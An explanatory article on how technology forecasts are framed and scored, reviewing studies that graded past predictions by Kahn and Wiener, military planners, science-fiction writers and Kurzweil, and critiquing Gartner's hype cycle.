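# Forecasting which technologies will mature by 2030: the record of expert and public predictions

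## What does it mean for a technology to mature, and how is a forecast of it scored?

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technology will first work, when people will be able to buy it, or how widely it will spread. Governments use these estimates to plan research and infrastructure, and companies use them to time their investments. The public mostly sees them as dates in the news, such as fusion power in thirty years or flying cars by the end of the decade. Many of those dates have passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. The result depends heavily on what the forecaster meant by "arrive" and how the person checking scores the forecast.

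In August 2013 Nissan (2013) announced that it would have "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive in multiple vehicles by the year 2020". A news report of the same day, *Nissan to have self-driving car on market in 2020* (2013), described motorists going hands-free while the car's computer had full control. Within a year the company was promising less, though it kept the 2020 date. Nissan's *Carlos Ghosn outlines launch timetable for autonomous drive technologies* listed automated lane controls and highway traffic management, and contrasted them with the "completely self-driving vehicles" that others were testing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nissan's driverless car* reported that the 2020 model would not be fully autonomous.

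By the end of 2019 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had a driverless zone of about 50 square miles, according to Inverse (2019). The forecast could be called true if it meant that a car would carry people on public roads with nobody at the wheel, but not if it meant that people could buy such a car. Hagerty's *Self-driving cars seem further away than ever* recalls a numerical version, in which experts as late as 2017 expected 10 million self-driving cars on American roads by 2020, a figure that proved too high by very nearly 10 million.

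### Stages of maturity

These readings correspond to stages that a technology can reach many years apart. The first is a laboratory result, an effect that researchers can produce under controlled conditions. The next is a demonstration, a first working instance, whatever its cost or reliability. The technology then gets its first paying customer, and later becomes a profitable service, whose income covers all its costs, including any staff the customer never sees. The last stage is mass adoption, when a large share of the people who could use the technology do.

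For most forecasts, a technology is mature when it is reliable, affordable and in routine use by paying customers. That takes more than a first sale, but it does not require a mass market. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) counted 582 launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which is a mature product even though hardly anyone will ever buy a launch. Robotaxi services (taxis with no driver on board, though remote staff may assist them) were at different stages when Brooks wrote. Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides, so it had no paying customers. Waymo was taking in about $350 million a year, which shows that customers will pay but not whether the service makes money.

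Engineers measure the early stages on a finer scale of technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency's guide *Technology and commercial readiness tools* credits Stan Sadin of NASA with developing them in 1974. As NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines them, level 1 requires a published basic principle, level 2 a described application and level 3 a proof of concept. At level 4 a rough component works in the laboratory, and at level 5 a better one works in realistic surroundings. Level 6 requires a prototype that deals with the critical problems of scale, and level 7 requires one that performs in the real operating environment. At level 8 the final product has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked in an actual mission.

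That list leaves out price, demand and the number of units. This is reasonable for a space agency, which may need a machine only a few times. The Apollo lunar module, for example, met the test for level 9 in 1969, though NASA was its only customer.

Energy technologies can stall for years after reaching level 9. The International Energy Agency tracks 640 of them and adds two stages to the scale: growing deployment in key markets, then wide deployment in several regions under market forces. According to the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), around 40% of the pre-commercial designs have moved up at least one step since 2020, but only 20% of the technologies that were at level 9 in 2020 have moved beyond it. About 115 technologies are now available but undeployed, almost 80 of them for more than five years. Some have been overtaken by better approaches, and the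 steps above level 9 may simply be longer than the steps below it. But most of the obstacles the IEA describes are not technical. For example, grid regulation is cautious, and landlords have little reason to pay for insulation that saves their tenants money. ARENA has developed a separate Commercial Readiness Index for this stage. Carbon Trust's *Assessing the commercial maturity of renewable energy technologies* explains that the index is needed because a technology has to prove that it is commercially viable as well as that it works.

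### The forms a forecast can take

A forecast also needs a date, and the way a forecaster attaches the date determines what could refute it.

| Form | Example | When events can show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Point date | "in 2030" | On arrival before 2030, or at the end of 2030 |
| "By" a year | "by the end of 2030" | Only when the deadline passes |
| "No earlier than" a year | "no earlier than 2030" | Only on arrival before 2030 |
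| Probability by a date | "70% by the end of 2030" | Never from one outcome, unless the probability was 0% or 100% |
| Full distribution | "10% by 2028, 50% by 2032, 90% by 2045" | Never from one outcome, but each date passed adds evidence |

A promoter's forecast that a technology will arrive "by 2040" can't be proved wrong until 2040, while a sceptic's forecast of "no earlier than 2040" is wrong only if the technology arrives before then, so it is right even if the technology never arrives. In 2018, for example, Brooks predicted that Americans with enough money would be able to buy a flying car no earlier than 2036, and added that this might well not happen even by 2050.

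Sceptical forecasts of this form are scarce in the older literature. Carie Mullins found none in the data set for *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a study of predictions in documents from the 1960s to 2000. Everyday wording can also make it unclear which form a forecast takes. Mullins reads "ten years away" as a claim that something will *not* happen sooner, but many listeners would take it to mean that it will happen then. "By 2030" can mean by the first day of that year or by the last.

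A full distribution avoids some of this by assigning probabilities across many years. Manifold's *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)*, a play-money market, covers cars that can drive themselves anywhere in all conditions. In a copy from March 2026, the probabilities rose from about 5% for the earliest years to more than 95% for 2050. Each year, one more of these probabilities can be checked against what happened.

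### Fixing the question in advance

A resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, that determines whether a forecast came true. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares it to a legal contract, in that two careful readers should agree on what counts.

In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood sets out the terms of his $10,000 wager with fellow programmer John Carmack. Carmack wins if fully autonomous cars that meet SAE J3016 level 5 are "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by January 1, 2030. Level 5 means that the car performs all driving tasks under all conditions, with an exception for natural disasters and emergencies. These terms are far better than "self-driving cars by 2030", but they could still be disputed because they don't specify how many cities or what price. The Manifold question has a price guideline of roughly $200,000 in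 2024 dollars and requires availability in both the United States and Europe, so the bet and the question could resolve differently on the same facts.

Precise wording alone does not solve the problem. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes questions where everyone agrees on the answer, but the answer no longer addresses what people wanted to know. Other questions cannot be answered, and Metaculus does not score them. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question made no provision for them.

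### Scoring probabilities

A probability calls for a score where a flat prediction would get a verdict. The most common score comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that would give forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they believed. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the mean squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes:

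Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose three people forecast whether a company will open a driverless taxi service by a certain date. They say 90%, 50% and 10%, and the service does not open by then. Their scores are 0.9² = 0.81, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.1² = 0.01. If it had opened, the 90% and 10% forecasters would have swapped scores.

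Brier's original formula also counts the probability that the event does not happen, so for yes-or-no questions it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles all these figures. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the forecasting tournament the project won used the original version, so readers have to halve its scores to compare them with most others.

Because the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule, under which the forecaster's score is the probability given to whatever happened. Under that rule, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points by saying so, but 0.70 by exaggerating to 100%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same person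 can expect 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by claiming 100%.

A score means little without a comparison, usually with the base rate, which is how often the event occurred in a set of similar past cases (a reference class). In an example of Brier's, rain fell on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring about 0.095, so they contained information about which occasions would be wet. For a new technology, it is hard to decide which past cases are similar.

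Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier checked, it rained in only about half the cases where forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more. Calibration is only part of skill. A forecaster who gives the base rate of rain every day will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

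A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. The person who gave the taxi service 90% may still be an excellent forecaster, since one in ten of such a forecaster's 90% events should fail, and the person who gave it 10% may say 10% about everything. It takes something like a hundred independent cases to distinguish a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time. Over ten forecasts, the difference is about one event, which often happens by chance. Technology forecasters rarely have a hundred independent cases. If twenty carmakers miss their dates because the same problem proved hard, their misses are closer to one independent case than to twenty.

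### Where scoring goes wrong

Most published forecasts have neither probabilities nor resolution criteria, so scorers have to interpret them. In *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2016) listed the probabilities that people attach to common phrases. "Could happen" ranged from 2% to 56%, and "a real possibility" from 22% to 89%. Vague quantities also make forecasts hard to score. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, gave the iPhone "no chance" of "any significant market share". Shortform, summarising a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, points out that this can't strictly be called a bad forecast without a meaning for "significant", even though it looks like one of the worst in the history of consumer electronics.

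Mullins wrote a dictionary for interpreting vague terms. It defined "soon" as one to five years, treated "likely" as a prediction that the event would happen, and excluded statements with "may" from the forecasts. This makes the scoring consistent, but it cannot recover what the forecasters meant. Only 22% of the forecasts that Mullins's team checked needed no interpretation. One 1964 forecast predicted that soldiers would carry light rocket weapons by 1984. The bazooka dates from 1942, so the team assumed that they were probably misreading the forecast.

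The terms in a forecast can also change meaning or become outdated after it is published. Mullins came across predictions about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which have both since broken up. The meaning of "self-driving car" has shifted towards taxi services, and that of "flying car" towards electric aircraft that don't drive on roads.

If a technology predicted for 2000 arrives in 2001, the forecast is wrong, but it seems less wrong than if the technology had never arrived. Mullins allowed a margin of 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast made in 1990 counted as a success if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Wider margins make it easier to succeed by chance. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 1.6% of the time if it had to hit the exact year, 21% with the 30% margin, and 60% with a margin as long as the forecast itself.

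Mullins also recorded the error in years, negative when the event came earlier than forecast and positive when it came later. This keeps more information than a pass or fail, but the average leaves out technologies that have not arrived, because they have no date to compare with the forecast. Leaving them out makes forecasters look less overoptimistic than they were.

Some forecasters score their own predictions, as Brooks does publicly every January. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in Brooks's words, "looks and feels like this". Brooks does not count the prediction as wrong, and the scorecard has a category for such cases called "hemming and hawing". Brooks's reasons are that remote staff help the cars out of trouble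 and that the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers would.

The objection about remote staff is reasonable, because their wages affect whether the service can ever make a profit. But a passenger using the ordinary definition of a robotaxi would say that the forecast was too pessimistic by about seven years. In a later update, Brooks graded every prediction dated before 2030, including some whose dates had not yet arrived. The page still shows the original wording of each prediction, so readers who disagree with his grades can assign their own.

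## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Researchers who have checked long-range technology forecasts report success rates from 14% to 89%. The rates vary partly because forecasters have done much better with computing than with most other fields, but much of the variation comes from how each researcher checked the forecasts.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known list of old technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn was known for his work on nuclear strategy at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute and turned to the long-term future. The book lists 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the twentieth century.

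Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade all 100 forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the procedure. Eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true and 3 meant "Not Yet". About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

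The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers through business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. Their four worst-rated forecasts included two on human hibernation, one for hours or days and one for months or years, and one on the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

Albright sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to computing and communications equipment steadily becoming more capable and cheaper, a trend anyone could already see in 1967. Falling costs let more people experiment with the technology, which kept the trend going. A forecaster who assumed that the trend would continue would have done well.

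Muehlhauser, who was studying forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought the grading was reasonable but found the 45% figure hard to interpret. Nobody in 1967 had asked other informed people about the same 100 innovations, so there is no way to tell which forecasts were daring and which were obvious. Many were also ambiguous. The judges agreed about satellite broadcasts but disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", a much vaguer forecast. He adds that averaging these ratings is technically improper because the gap between "Bingo" and "Okay" may not equal the gap between "Oops" and "What?", but he doubts that this changed the overall result much.

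His more serious criticism concerns Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each item had a great likelihood of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive, or fewer if "great likelihood" meant a probability of, say, 65%.

Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which Kahn and Wiener would have made even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the items on the main list were more likely than that, each must have had a probability above 83%. Someone who gave all 100 forecasts a probability of 90% would have earned a Brier score of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by someone who knew nothing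 and always said 50%. In their defence, Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Albright devised his explanation to fit results he already had, so it needs testing on other forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) comes close to such a test. Kott and Perconti collected forecasts of military technology, most of them for 2020, from five sources from the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army study, a book of technical analysis and a thriller written by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, mostly about ground warfare, such as a prediction that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout.

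Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army graded the statements, each judging only those on subjects they knew. Every statement received at least four grades, on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than averaging the grades, and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

A statement counted as entirely true if the technology had reached readiness level 8, meaning that a finished system had passed its tests, or if somebody was selling or using it, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. This threshold was chosen because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment in quantity. It is much lower than maturity, since one experimental unit in one army would meet it, whatever the unit cost.

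By this standard the average grade was 0.76. If every statement graded 0.5 or higher counts as correct, the rate is 81% (66 of 81). The third figure, 89%, is the share of statements that pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still going on. That figure is useful to a research manager, but it doesn't measure accuracy in the ordinary sense, because forecasts of systems that don't yet exist, such as past forecasts of fusion power, would also count.

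The difference between fields was similar to the one in Albright's results. Forecasts about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control, which mainly concern information, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Averages for individual fields ranged from 0.50 for weapons fired at visible targets to 0.95 for sensing. With half marks counted as success, forecasters were right on 36 of 38 informational statements and 30 of 43 physical ones. If the statements were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in 200 times. They aren't fully independent, because several concern the same drones or lasers, but two studies with different forecasters, decades and judges have now found the same pattern. Kott and Perconti say the reasons for it are far from obvious.

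There are some reasons to be cautious about the overall 76%. Perconti was director of the Army Research Laboratory and Kott its chief scientist, and they conclude that forecasts like these can guide spending on long-term research. They also rewrote the forecasts before grading them. If a forecast said a technology might be available if research went well, they changed it to say the technology would be available, which penalized cautious forecasters. They dropped statements that were too vague to grade, which probably raised the score. They did the grading in 2018, so technologies that arrived in the last two years of the forecast period didn't count.

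The 81 statements also include opposite predictions. Two sources expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while a third expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. Forecasts of electromagnetic guns conflicted in a similar way. Because somebody was going to be right whatever happened, the average describes the pool of forecasts better than it describes any one forecaster. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeated the result for the NATO Defense College as "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

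### Horizon and method

Neither study shows whether accuracy falls as the horizon gets longer, since each covers forecasts for a single period. Fye and colleagues (2013), as summarised by Kott and Perconti, found that about 38% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at 11 years or more. Open Philanthropy then commissioned Mullins, who had worked on that study, to examine long horizons in more detail and include subjects other than technology.

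The new study took its forecasts from 16 documents, including reports by NASA, RAND and the United Nations. Of the 761 forecasts specific enough to assess, the researchers established what had happened for 435, and 152 of those (35%) had succeeded. A forecast succeeded if the event fell within Mullins's 30% margin around the predicted date, or within the forecaster's own range of dates.

| Group | Successes | Rate |
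|---|---|---|
| **By method** | | |
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |
| **By horizon** | | |
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% |
| **By field** | | |
| Demographics | 56 of 135 | 41% |
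| Natural resources | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 47 of 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 10 of 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 17 of 91 | 19% |

(The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.)

The low score for expert opinion comes almost entirely from a 1964 RAND study, an early Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds. All the forecasts from qualitative trend analysis come from a single NASA report. The comparison of methods therefore relies on a few documents about different subjects, so it can't show that the choice of method caused the difference in scores.

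Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time after a few extreme cases were removed, compared with 21% for an uninformed guess. With 58 forecasts, this difference is too small to show that the experts did worse than guessing. Mullins concludes that all the methods did better than guessing, but the statistics do not support this for expert opinion, because the test checked only whether any method was clearly worse.

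Forecasts of more than 20 years did as well as ten-year forecasts, but they were counted as correct within a wider margin. The margin was three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine for a 30-year one. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed about 12% of the time at a ten-year horizon and about 32% at a 30-year horizon. The ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time, nearly three times as often as guessing, while the longest forecasts did hardly better than guessing.

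Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, which reviews this work, finds the model behind the guess rates unconvincing. Even without the model, a wider window is easier to hit, so equal success rates don't mean equal skill. It is also unclear why the success rate for long horizons was 14% in the older study and about 35% in the newer one, when both used the 30% margin. Open Philanthropy chose the newer study's documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may have raised its rate. The newer study also covered a wider range of subjects, but that doesn't explain the difference, because its technology forecasts alone had a 37% success rate.

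Mullins also found that forecasters were as likely to be too pessimistic about dates as too optimistic. The RAND experts were too pessimistic by about six years on average. Some of their forecasts may have been misread, because several of the things they predicted seem to have existed already in 1964. The finding of overall balance is based only on the 236 forecasts in the statistical analysis with a known arrival date. It excludes the other 187, including those for any technology that had not arrived by 2018, so it can't show that forecasters in general had no bias towards optimism.

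### Are famous futurists any better?

The dispute over individual futurists is mostly about how to grade them. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published scores for three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to answer critics who said that nobody could forecast the long-run future and that his own forecasts about AI were therefore worthless. He picked these three because they were famous for their stories, which reduced the risk of selecting people who were famous for having guessed right.

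To score the writers' predictions, the consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction. Contractors marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend behind it. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

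| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Rate if the third group counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky leaves ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages. A stricter reader might count near misses as incorrect. The last column counts both groups as incorrect, so it shows the lowest the rates could be. The choice matters most for Asimov's predictions about what technology would be able to do. Of these, 11 were correct, 4 were incorrect and 8 were ambiguous or near misses, so the rate is 73% if those 8 are left out and 48% if they count as incorrect.

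Karnofsky judges the forecasters more by how hard their predictions look than by the percentage they got right. Asimov impressed him most. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be planned. He also wrote that people would read documents and books on the screens of their telephones, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only 1 of 17 difficult predictions right. Several of his correct predictions were almost certain to come true, such as that there would be no time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have found one.

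Leech (2022) says in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either", which fairly describes the counts. Whether that amounts to "fine" depends on what one expected, and Karnofsky admits that he has no quantitative benchmark and that others could read the same results differently.

### Kurzweil's 86%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims a far better record. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, and Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded the results himself. Of 147 predictions, he rated 115 "entirely correct" and 12 "essentially correct", which together make 86%. He rated another 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He was still citing the 86% to Fortune (2017), and when the magazine asked for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

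Other people's grades are far below the 86% Kurzweil gave himself. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the same forecasts for 2009 into 172 predictions and recruited nine volunteers to mark them. Their grades were 42% "true" or "weakly true" and 46% "false" or "weakly false". A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, gave 30% and 57%. These are shares of all the grades, not of the predictions, and most of the volunteers marked only some of the list. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The book's forecasts for 2019 did worse. According to Karnofsky, a later round of grading found 52% of them flatly false.

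One of the 147 predictions helps explain the gap. Kurzweil predicted that computers with high-resolution displays would come in sizes from "rings and pins and credit cards" to a slim book, and he marks this essentially correct. His evidence includes electronic books, a computer worn on the wrist, and the iPod nano, which was not much larger than a credit card and which people clipped to their clothes. The grade is generous, because the predicted range starts with rings and he offers no ring with a high-resolution display. A grader who reads the prediction literally has to mark it wrong, while one who asks whether computers became small and wearable will mark it roughly right.

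Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counts the printer on the desk to get near a dozen, and adds that chips with several processing cores will soon raise the number. A reader of Armstrong's article objected that a chip with several cores is still one computer. Kurzweil also marks as correct his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, citing as one example a jacket with up to 24 pockets for gadgets.

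Strict graders can be unfair too. One critic marked as false Kurzweil's prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard. The original passage was about devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions, so smartphones and tablets should count. With those included, Kurzweil has a good case. Volunteers may also mark a prediction false because they don't know that the product it describes exists.

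Even the number of predictions is open to argument. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier self-assessment of the same book, in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and judged 102 of them (94%) entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong's list of 172 includes one prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and another that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Counting them separately gives a score of 50%, although the only correct part was that local roads would remain mostly conventional.

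Futurists who grade their own forecasts often report high scores. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist who made forecasts in the 1990s for 2025 reports that 66% were correct and another 22% essentially correct. Forecasters who grade themselves have the advantage of knowing what they meant, but they also have the most to gain from interpreting their forecasts generously.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

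The military forecasters scored 76%, Kahn and Wiener 45% and the documents in Mullins's study 35%. Ranking these results would mean very little, because each percentage measures something different.

Forecasters can score highly by choosing easy questions. Open Philanthropy's example is a forecast that the world's population will still be above 5 billion in ten years. Arb is the only one of these groups that tried to rate difficulty throughout, and its raters had to guess, decades later, what had seemed obvious at the time. By these ratings, Heinlein got 6% of his difficult predictions right and 42% of the others, so his overall accuracy depends heavily on how many of each he made.

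The studies also differ in which forecasts they kept. Albright's panel graded every item on a published list, however vague. Mullins could not establish the outcome of 43% of the assessable forecasts, for lack of time or information, and Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague or that concerned secret technologies. These differences may affect the measured accuracy, because forecasts that are easy to check may be easier or harder to get right than the rest. Population forecasts, for example, are easy to check because governments count people, but they are also easier to get right because population changes slowly.

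Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on how strictly its date is applied. Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one for 2012. The prediction failed if taken literally but succeeded under Mullins's margin. Kurzweil would allow more leeway. He has bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. He argues that if this happened in 2033, he would lose the money but his view of the future would still be "essentially correct".

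Early arrivals cause the opposite problem. If an innovation forecast for 2000 arrived in 1975, Albright's judges could give the forecast full marks, but Mullins would mark it wrong because the innovation came too early. This may partly explain why Kahn and Wiener's book scored about 45% with Albright's judges and 38% (12 out of 32) with Mullins. Albright's judges and Mullins also graded different parts of the book, since Mullins included forecasts about population and the labour force.

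Finally, most of these percentages cannot be compared with what chance would produce. Kott and Perconti describe one exception, a study of mental health care in which forecasters said in 1981 which of 18 developments would happen within 30 years and which would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Tossing a coin would get 9 right on average, so the result shows some skill, though not a great deal. No such comparison is possible for Kahn and Wiener's list, because nobody knows how many innovations they could have named instead. The success rates above also leave out technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them. Kott and Perconti consider these omissions as serious as false predictions, particularly for an army that an enemy might surprise, but they did not measure them.

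## Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

The hype cycle is a curve on which expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse and then recover as the technology becomes useful. The research and consulting firm Gartner has published charts based on it since 1995, and many people in business treat it as a general description of how technologies develop. Each chart is also a set of forecasts, because a technology's position on the curve implies what should happen next. Only about a fifth of technologies complete the cycle, according to the best available estimate.

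### How Gartner draws the curve

In 1992 Howard Fosdick wrote in a small trade magazine that publicity for an innovation peaks well before a company's computing department can use it. According to the technology writer David Gerard, the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted Fosdick's graph for a 1995 report, "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". Fosdick had wanted to help readers tell which technologies had a future, and did not assume that any given one would recover from its hype.

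Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, set out the method in detail. The vertical axis of their chart is visibility and the horizontal axis is maturity. The curve has five phases:

| Phase | What happens | Share of the target audience using it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts attention, usually before any usable product exists | None |
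| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups multiply, while most companies look into the technology without acting | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail publicly, suppliers merge or close, and the press loses interest | Under 5% |
| Slope of enlightenment | Second- and third-generation products appear, and companies learn where they help | Under 5%, rising to about 30% |
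| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption begins | About 30% and rising |

The plateau is a different threshold from maturity. If a tenth of a product's potential customers use it every day, it could be mature and still be on Gartner's "slope of enlightenment", the stage before the plateau.

Gartner also estimates how long each technology will take to reach the plateau: less than two years, two to five, five to ten, or more than ten. Linden and Fenn described three typical speeds for the whole cycle. "Fast-track" technologies, such as instant messaging and text messages, take two to four years. Signs of one include ease of use and the ability to run on existing infrastructure. "Normal" technologies take five to eight years. "Long-fuse" technologies, such as email and the internet, take one or two decades because they need advances in basic science, new infrastructure, new regulation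 or skills that few people have.

Analysts decide by consensus where a technology sits on the hype cycle. Early in the cycle they go mainly by the amount of hype, and later they give more weight to performance and adoption. A technology can have different positions for different uses. In 2003, speech recognition was on the "slope of enlightenment" in call centres but in the "trough of disillusionment" on desktop computers.

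Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) object in *The hype cycle model* that Gartner has never defined the vertical axis properly. Its label has shifted over the years between visibility and expectations, but a technology can be highly visible because people expect it to fail. Investors, engineers and customers may also expect different things, and Gartner gives no rule for combining their views.

They also question how Gartner constructs the curve. Gartner adds a burst of hype, which rises and falls, to an S-curve of technical progress, which starts slowly, climbs and levels off. The sum has a peak, a dip and a recovery. The recovery comes entirely from the S-curve, so anyone who draws a recovery has already assumed that the technology will succeed. If the technology never gets good enough to use, the line falls and stays down. If it gets good quickly, while the hype is still high, there may be no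 dip.

### What could prove it wrong

Under the hype cycle model, expectations for a technology peak and then fall into a trough, after which the technology recovers and reaches the plateau in roughly the labelled time. Any of these four claims could turn out to be false for a given technology. Linden and Fenn were confident about the first two, writing that most technologies would "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment because people react to different technologies in the same way.

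But they allowed for many exceptions. Fast-track technologies skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, such as artificial intelligence, repeatedly go through enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghost" technologies basically work but attract too few buyers, and "extinct" ones lose to a competitor before they reach the plateau.

These are sensible descriptions of what happens to some technologies, but together they cover almost any history a technology could have, so they only help a forecaster who can choose the right one in advance. Linden and Fenn admitted that the most extreme fast-track cases are difficult to detect beforehand. Their report lists video on demand both as a long-fuse technology that seemed to be always emerging and as a ghost. Streaming has since made video on demand an ordinary way to watch films, but a reader in 2003 could not have told from the report whether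 to expect that.

### What happened to the technologies on the charts

For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's first hype cycle chart, from 1995, and every chart for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. He concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". Many technologies appeared on the charts and then died. Icon Ventures, the firm where he worked, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well".

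Mullany also found that the charts had missed important technologies, including open-source software, the Hadoop system for processing large amounts of data on many machines, and virtualization, which lets one server do the work of several. He was well placed to notice the omission of virtualization because he had worked for VMware, which sells virtualization software. Other technologies appeared late. Gerard points out that the smartphone first appeared in 2006 on the slope, having never been shown at a peak.

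A technology's disappearance from the chart is only weak evidence that it failed. Gartner (2025) profiles about 2,000 technologies a year and selects a short list for its emerging-technologies chart, so analysts may drop an entry because they found another more interesting. The technology may also have been renamed, or it may still appear on one of Gartner's over 130 more specialised charts.

A technology's position on the hype cycle can be a poor guide to whether it will succeed. CIO (2010) reported that 4G mobile networks and 3D flat-panel televisions were both approaching the peak on the 2010 chart. 4G became a standard mobile service, while manufacturers gave up on 3D television.

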